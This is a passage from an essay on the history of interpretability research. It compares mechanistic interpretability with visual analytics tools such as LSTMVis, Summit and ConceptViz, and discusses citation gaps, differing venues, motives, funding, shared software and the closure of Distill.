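Steering a model by adding a direction to its activations relies on a similar property. Methods for reading information out of hidden states are also older than many newcomers realized. By 2019, critics had shown that some of these methods seemed to extract more information from random vectors than from trained ones. A similar problem came up in 2025, when Heap and colleagues found that automated explanations of SAE features could score about as well on random models as on trained ones.

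Stephen Casper, a co-author of the review by Sharkey and colleagues, made a broader version of this criticism in a 2023 series of online posts, arguing that safety-minded interpretability researchers are isolated from the wider field and repeat or rename earlier work. For example, Casper compared superposition with older research on *disentanglement*, the attempt to make each unit of a network represent one factor.

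The comparison is only partly convincing. Both lines of research start from neurons that mix several concepts. But the pentagon example has five features and only two neurons, so no rearrangement could give each feature its own neuron. A theory of how networks store more features than they have neurons adds to the observation that neurons mix concepts, even if the older work should have been cited.

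Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with advances. Earlier researchers had described what individual attention heads do, whereas the circuit for repeated sequences explains how pairs of heads work together. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have also more often tested their claims about attention by intervention than earlier researchers did. Saphra and Wiegreffe both published on language models before the newcomers arrived, so they aren't neutral, but these concessions make their account more credible.

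The history of language researchers supports the case about visualization only by analogy. The timing is similar, and LSTMVis was a tool for studying language models. But language researchers published findings about models, often using methods that the newcomers would later adopt, so the overlap was easier to see. A paper that mainly presents a visualization may look less relevant to someone searching for evidence about a circuit.

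The separation from language research has also narrowed. The 2026 review by Barez and colleagues, whose co-authors include Yanai Elazar, who led the work on amnesic probing, and Saphra, discusses the earlier language research at length in its history. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that language researchers had financial and social reasons to adopt the "mechanistic" label. ConceptViz and DECODE suggest that some visualization researchers are moving the same way, but two systems are too few to show a trend.

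### When the separation is a matter of definition

How far apart the fields are depends partly on what "mechanistic" means. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of the term, which lead to different answers for the systems described earlier:

| Meaning of "mechanistic interpretability" | LSTMVis and Summit | ConceptViz |
|---|---|---|
| Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a network | No | Partly, through steering |
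| Any research that describes a network's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Research by members of the mechanistic interpretability community | No | No |
| Any research on interpreting AI | Yes | Yes |

Under the third meaning, the two traditions are separate by definition. Saphra and Wiegreffe assign a paper to a community according to its lead authors' background, so the same tool could count as mechanistic if it came from Anthropic but not if it came from Georgia Tech.

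The first meaning is the most useful for judging evidence, but it doesn't divide the two fields cleanly. Seq2Seq-Vis, a visual analytics tool, lets users intervene on a model by redirecting its attention. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that current work in mechanistic interpretability seldom refers to causality, and that many authors now use the term for any inspection of a model's internals. Some researchers want to require a complete causal path from input to output. Even the standard circuit for repeated sequences would not meet that requirement, because it doesn't explain how the model recognizes the repetition or how it turns the retrieved token into a prediction.

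### Different venues and rewards

The reference lists are direct evidence that the fields read different publications. Sharkey and colleagues cite forum posts, interactive essays and software demonstrations, but nothing from IEEE VIS. The LSTMVis team's papers strengthen this evidence because roughly the same people wrote them. Their papers in machine learning and general science venues were cited, but their visualization paper was not.

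Another explanation is that the venues reward different kinds of work. A typical IEEE VIS paper on this topic presents a new system and illustrates it with examples, while a typical mechanistic interpretability paper presents a finding about a model. Hohman and colleagues used Summit's finding about the tench to demonstrate the system, and didn't test whether the classifier needs its finger channels. They would have had more reason to run that test if their paper had depended on the result.

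The difference in what people publish is well documented. A plausible guess is that reviewers and hiring committees cause it. Interviews with reviewers and a comparison of accepted and rejected papers would help test this. Alternatively, people who already like building tools may choose visualization, in which case the venues would reflect their interests more than shape them.

### Different questions

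ActiVis was built to help engineers work with their models, so the natural test is whether it helps them. A circuit is a claim about how a network computes something, which researchers would naturally test by changing the computation. The result of one test can be useless for the other. An engineer could use a display to find mislabelled data without learning anything about how the network computes its answers, and a researcher could correctly describe a circuit in a form that no engineer can use.

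There is direct evidence that the fields have concentrated on different questions. Sharkey and colleagues divide interpretability research into three strands: building models that are easy to understand from the start, explaining why a model made a particular decision, and mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a model solves a general class of problems. The largest group of visual analytics systems in La Rosa and colleagues' survey is for feature attribution, which belongs to the second strand. Saliency maps, from which Olah wanted to distinguish circuits, belong there too. Mechanistic interpretability was therefore defined in contrast to the type of explanation that visual analytics systems most often display.

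Different research questions can't be the whole explanation, because they don't explain why someone would omit Summit, which belongs in the third strand. Summit examines how a network represents an entire class, and it studies channels in InceptionV1, the same network that Olah and colleagues analyzed in the circuits articles a year later.

The two traditions' questions also overlap, since two reviews of mechanistic interpretability treat usefulness to people as part of that field's task. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. Barez and colleagues evaluate mechanistic claims by five criteria, which are human interpretability, faithfulness, completeness, stability and causal validity.

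Weak evaluations in visual analytics do not fully explain why mechanistic interpretability researchers stayed away from it, because much of the work in their own field is open to the same criticism. Sharkey and colleagues report that, according to critics, interpretability researchers often leave out comparisons with methods that need no interpretation and grade their tools "on their own curve". They add that few interpretability tools have made leading AI systems safer in practice.

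### Different motives and money

Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the founders of the mechanistic interpretability community as AI safety researchers who had philosophical arguments for why interpretability matters. The two reviews also focus on safety. Sharkey and colleagues want to monitor AI systems for signs of dangerous reasoning, and Barez and colleagues ask whether understanding models makes them safer. By contrast, the ActiVis team wanted to help Facebook's engineers, and the GAN Lab team wanted to teach beginners.

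The difference in motives is well documented, but its effect on what researchers read is less certain. Someone worried about deceptive AI might reasonably skip a paper on sorting questions into six categories, even if its method would apply to both problems. But motives alone don't determine what researchers read. Sharkey and colleagues, for example, cite plenty of language research that had nothing to do with safety.

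The effect of funding is harder to assess. The foundation Schmidt Sciences funded the review by Sharkey and colleagues, whose authors include employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the safety organization Apollo Research. Funding for AI safety has probably allowed mechanistic interpretability to grow quickly and to build its own forums and workshops, which would make outside literature easier to ignore. But corporate support doesn't distinguish the two fields, because Facebook, Google and IBM also took part in visual analytics projects. A convincing test would compare grants and jobs across the fields, but Saphra and Wiegreffe's account covers only language research.

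### The change from neurons to features

The older visual analytics systems may have displayed the wrong things. Many of them show neurons or channels, which mechanistic interpretability researchers have largely replaced with learned features. Someone working on SAEs today would therefore have little use for ActiVis or Summit in their original form.

It does not explain how the separation began. When Summit appeared in 2019, researchers publishing in *Distill* were also studying channels, and language researchers were still studying single neurons. Work on SAEs for language models became prominent only in 2023. If anything, SAE features have brought the fields closer. Gemma Scope and Neuronpedia gave visualization researchers millions of public features to organize and explanations to check, and coordinated views suit both tasks.

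The speed of the change may still have contributed. La Rosa and colleagues found that visual analytics systems typically appear years after the types of model they display. ConceptViz likewise appeared about two years after the first prominent SAE papers. LSTMVis had a worse problem, because transformers began to displace recurrent networks soon after its release. When models and methods change this quickly, a carefully designed system can be out of date before many researchers have heard of it. That seems likely to have discouraged adoption, but no study has surveyed researchers about it.

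### Prototypes and shared libraries

The availability of software may matter too. Most of the papers that La Rosa and colleagues surveyed came with neither code nor an online demonstration, so a researcher who wanted to try one of these systems would have had to rebuild it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers, by contrast, have shared SAEs, circuit-tracing software and a common website for browsing features. Barez and colleagues released programming notebooks with their review so that readers can reproduce key findings.

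Shared tools make it easier for projects to build on one another and give researchers a practical reason to cite each other. ConceptViz uses and cites public SAEs because they save a great deal of computation. Few older visual analytics systems offered mechanistic interpretability researchers anything comparable.

LSTMVis doesn't fit this explanation well. Its code was public and outside researchers used it, but Sharkey and colleagues don't cite it, so public code was evidently not enough. The tool may also have needed maintenance and support for new models, which academic teams often struggle to provide after finishing a paper. The lack of code is well documented, but its role in keeping the fields apart is still a guess.

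### The loss of a common journal

The closure of *Distill* may also have helped keep the two traditions apart. The journal stopped publishing new articles in 2021, the year the circuits researchers turned to language models. Those researchers had moved to Anthropic, where they began publishing on their own site. Their articles still had interactive figures, but the site was not a journal to which people from both fields could submit work, as *Distill* had been.

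If *Distill* had been connecting the two fields, citations between them should have fallen after 2021, at least until the first visual analytics systems for SAE features appeared. Nobody seems to have counted these citations. Counting them would be fairly easy, since it requires only the reference lists of papers from IEEE VIS and the main mechanistic interpretability venues before and after 2021.
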